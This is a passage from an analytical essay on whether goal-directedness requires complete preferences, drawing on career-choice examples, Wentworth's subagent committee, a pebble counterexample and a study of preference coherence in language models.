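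Benavoli and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, on which the agent may take an option only if it comes top on at least one of its utility functions. To see the difference, suppose the graduate could also teach music for £48,000, with half a unit of creative value:

| | Creative value worth 10 | Creative value worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at £60,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Music at £40,000 | 50 | 70 |
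| Teaching at £48,000 | 53 | 63 |
| Coin toss between law and music | 55 | 65 |

Sen's standard allows the graduate to choose teaching, because neither law nor music beats it on both functions. The stricter rule forbids that choice, because law ranks highest on the first function and music on the second. One argument for the stricter rule is that, on both functions, tossing a coin between law and music scores higher on average than teaching. But the rule seems too strict as part of a definition of goal-directedness. Few people would choose a career by tossing a coin, and a graduate who becomes a teacher is plainly still pursuing goals.

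Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more modest requirement for machines, that their preferences be complete within a context but need not be complete across contexts. For people, this would mean that the graduate could rank everything within a musical career without being able to rank music against law. But gaps can also occur within a career, as when one teacher is better on technique and another on interpretation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that machines should follow the norms of their roles. Wang similarly objects that those norms can themselves produce incommensurable options.

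### Wentworth's committee

The committee whose members can each veto a change began as Wentworth's model of what an agent does when it has a gap. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of John and David, who have to share a pizza:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to mushroom. No single utility function fits John and David's joint preferences, because they rank mushroom and pepperoni against each other but can't rank anchovy against either. In the same way, Maya prefers the flat at the lower rent but can't rank the cottage against the flat at either rent.

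The committee model resembles the graduate's two ways of weighing careers, and it explains why people with gaps in their preferences often stay where they are. It doesn't cover Ben, who has two offers and no current job to keep. And if it treats every gap as a veto, it can't describe someone who happily moves from law to music but could just as happily have stayed.

Wentworth has since given up the view that such a committee is a stable alternative to a utility maximiser. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that John and David would do better to sign a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common, they can randomise whether each promise takes effect, so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and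 mushroom less often, and each gains one point every time pepperoni replaces mushroom. Under the contract, the committee acts on a complete ranking.

Wentworth and Lorell mention several ways this could fail. John and David might expect different offers, or be unable to agree on terms. Signing the contract also requires them to think ahead, which the model assumes they do not do when they trade. The argument has a more basic limit as a defence of including completeness in a definition, because it concerns what an agent with gaps in its preferences has reason to become, and only an agent that already pursues goals has a reason to sign the contract.

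### Excluding systems with no preferences

Weaker definitions risk the opposite error of counting things that pursue no goals as goal-directed. A pebble has no strict preferences, so it never takes one option while preferring another, and it meets Sen's standard. It also meets the definition that allows several utility functions, because the set can contain any function u and its negative, −u. Whenever u ranks x above y, −u ranks y above x, so no option is better than another on both functions and any behaviour is acceptable.

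Requiring completeness does not exclude the pebble either, since its behaviour fits the empty utility function that Abel and colleagues warn about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about an "agent" that does nothing. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, and they show that any system without such a triple counts as a utility maximiser. This test has the especially odd result that the pebble passes, because it has no preferences, while the graduate fails. The graduate prefers law at £61,000 (B) to law at £60,000 (A) but has no preference between music (C) and either of them.

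| Requirement | Graduate with a gap | Pebble |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | Fails | Passes |
| No strongly incomplete preferences | Fails | Passes |
| Several utility functions, with the unanimity rule | Passes | Passes |
| Never takes an option when it prefers another | Passes | Passes |
| The same, with some strict preferences that guide its choices | Passes | Fails |

To exclude the pebble, a definition must therefore require that the agent have strict preferences and act on them. A study of language models suggests that this is harder to test for than it sounds. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed half the time. A model passed on a set of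 seven versions if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed on 59.5% of the sets.

A system that always answered "A" would choose every version exactly half the time, so it would pass every test of this kind. If the graduate had a gap and tossed a coin for each answer, they would nearly always fail, because some better version would by chance be chosen slightly less often than the one before. The measure by itself therefore favours a system with no preferences over a person with a gap. Ajayi and colleagues also asked models to choose between two versions of the same statement. A system that always answered "A" would get only half of these right, whereas the models averaged 97%.

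Ajayi and colleagues did not design their study to detect gaps. They left out jobs and careers, partly because people disagree about what makes one better, and they allowed only two answers. Models usually gave the same answer each time they were asked the same question, so Ajayi and colleagues treat the models' reversals as incoherence. But a system with a gap could produce the same reversals if it had to answer and always answered the same wording in the same way. Allowing a third answer would help to distinguish gaps from incoherence, though it can also introduce errors. When Hosseini and colleagues let models answer that there was not enough information to decide, Claude 4.5 Sonnet sometimes chose that option for questions that had a definite answer.

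A weaker definition also has to say how much of an agent's behaviour its preferences must settle. Counting the pairs of options it can rank measures this poorly. With music and two law salaries inside the gap, the graduate can rank one pair out of three. With music and 20 such salaries, they can rank 190 pairs out of 210, or 90%, but they are no better at choosing a career. *Ever since Ellsberg* reports that Karni and Vierø (2023) have constructed measures of how incomplete an investor's preferences are, in a setting where greater incompleteness leaves more portfolios that no other portfolio beats. For people in general, a better measure would weight each choice by how often they face it. A musician who chooses between careers once or twice, but between good and bad uses of an afternoon every day, would then score highly, and the pebble would still score zero.
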